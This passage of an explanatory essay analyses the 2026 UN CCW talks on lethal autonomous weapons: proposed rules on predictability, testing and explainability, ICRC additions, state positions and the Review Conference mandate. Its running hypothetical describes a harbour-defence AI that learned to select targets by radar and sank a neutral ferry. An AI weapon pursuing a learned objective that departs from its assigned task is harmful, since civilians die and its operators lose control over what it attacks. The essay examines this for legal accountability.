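| States must not use LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" | State A must be able to foresee what the system will attack and keep those attacks within the law |
| States must test LAWS, including in realistic and variable environments | The tests should include neutral ships |
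| The system's operation must meet requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Engineers should be able to find out that the system is selecting targets by their radar |

States argued for months over the words in the last row. At a consultation in January, some participants complained that the text no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. The July draft restored the language, but some governments objected that the terms were not agreed in IHL.

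In den Bosch responded by explaining what the terms meant in this context. He also softened a related requirement so that states would have to ensure only that a system can be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. When he presented the adopted report, he said that its measures to reduce risk were based on a similar requirement, which covered the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

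Predictability alone is a poor test for a system with a learned objective. The harbour defence, for example, is very predictable to anyone who knows what it has learned. State A might even argue that the prohibition did not apply because the system's effects could have been anticipated. Predictability is better interpreted as the ability of the people using the weapon to anticipate its effects with the knowledge they have. Explainability is more useful because it requires some means of discovering why the system chooses its targets.

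### Systems that change or depart from their task

The adopted report does not limit a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, such as its permitted targets or area of operation. France pointed this out a week after the adoption, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. France said the report also left out legal reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

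A limit on changing mission parameters would matter most for systems that keep learning in use, like Matthias's lift. It might not cover the harbour defence, which had finished learning before the navy switched it on. A treaty would need a separate rule requiring states to check, before using such a system, that what it has learned matches its assigned task.

Suppose that after the first sinking, State A adds ferries to its simulator and retrains the system. Retraining may remove the old objective, leave part of it in place or produce a different one. The state should therefore review the retrained system as if it were new, even though the missiles and radar are the same. The September report left the question of modified systems for future talks.

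### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but asked for two additions, one of which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs a surrendering column involves this danger.

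The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with objects that become targets only through their use. If soldiers borrow a civilian bus, for example, it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. This restriction was in the December draft but not in the July one.

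Neither addition would clearly have prevented the sinking. The harbour defence was not designed to target people, and its official targets were missiles, which are on the ICRC's list. A limit on authorised targets works only if the system has learned to stay within it. The limit would still simplify State B's legal claim if a court applied it to what a weapon actually attacks, because a ferry is not military by nature and State A could not argue that it had made an honest mistake about how the ferry was being used.

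The final report did not go as far as the ICRC wanted. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which implied a treaty obligation. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human control.

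### Whether existing law is enough

Russia holds that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must keep control, but wants each state to decide how. It also argues that the weapons can reduce the humanitarian harm of war. The United States has favoured voluntary norms. It wants the group to explain in more detail how existing law applies, and wants states to exchange information about their practice.

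This position handles attribution well, because State A is already responsible for what its navy's weapons do. But it lets governments choose their own standards of testing and control.

In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some see accountability gaps because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. For states, this is a weak argument for new rules, because their obligations make them answerable for their machines. Austria argued more convincingly that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated the draft as a good basis for negotiating a binding treaty, but not as an end in itself.

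Many of the same governments and groups also want to ban some systems outright. A ban has a legal advantage over a duty of care, because a state that uses a prohibited weapon breaks the rule whether or not it had good reason to trust the weapon. If the treaty also prohibited possession, the state would be in breach before the weapon killed anyone. But a ban also excludes weapons that might have spared civilians, and inspectors may struggle to tell a banned system from a permitted one that runs different software.

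Several governments take positions between these camps. India considers the agreed elements a strong foundation but prefers further deliberation and warns against stigmatising new technology. Switzerland wants a binding instrument and is open to combining it with political commitments. France would accept negotiations but also offered to work on a mandate that everyone could support.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

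Support for a treaty grew during the year. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted more than 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text at the start of the March session and over 70 at the end. The UN General Assembly had already asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

On 29 October, a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding.

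During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published a more specific count, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Jurist, a legal news service, says the 98 states either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Talks were due to end on 20 November but ran into the next morning. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

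The parties instead told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that they will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The mandate therefore guarantees neither a treaty nor any particular rule on responsibility.

News reports emphasised different parts of this result. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasised the agreement in its headline, while Løvold emphasised the failure to launch treaty negotiations. CNA also described the agreement as watered down and attributed this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty.

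### What restating the law adds

The statements on responsibility are most useful against a government that tries to deny responsibility for its weapon. If State A belongs to the CCW, it has joined a consensus that responsibility cannot pass to machines. State B could cite that consensus as evidence of how states understand existing law, and it would count against Lee's suggestion that greater autonomy might relieve a state of responsibility. The evidence carries some weight because governments that oppose a treaty also joined the consensus.

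But the law already supported the same answer. The statements do not settle whether an honest mistake prevents a breach, or how much testing is enough. They would not give the ferry passengers' families a court to go to, and In den Bosch's summary of the September report mentions no compensation fund, tribunal or strict liability. The talks do not cover most civilian AI agents, so a protocol on weapons would not have applied to the Medicare intrusion.

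A binding duty to test weapons in realistic conditions would add more than another statement about responsibility would. If State A had never tested its harbour defence with a neutral ship, State B could point to a specific breach without proving what anyone believed when the ferry sank. States could write such a duty into the text by 2028, but under the consensus rule any one of them could block it from becoming a CCW protocol.
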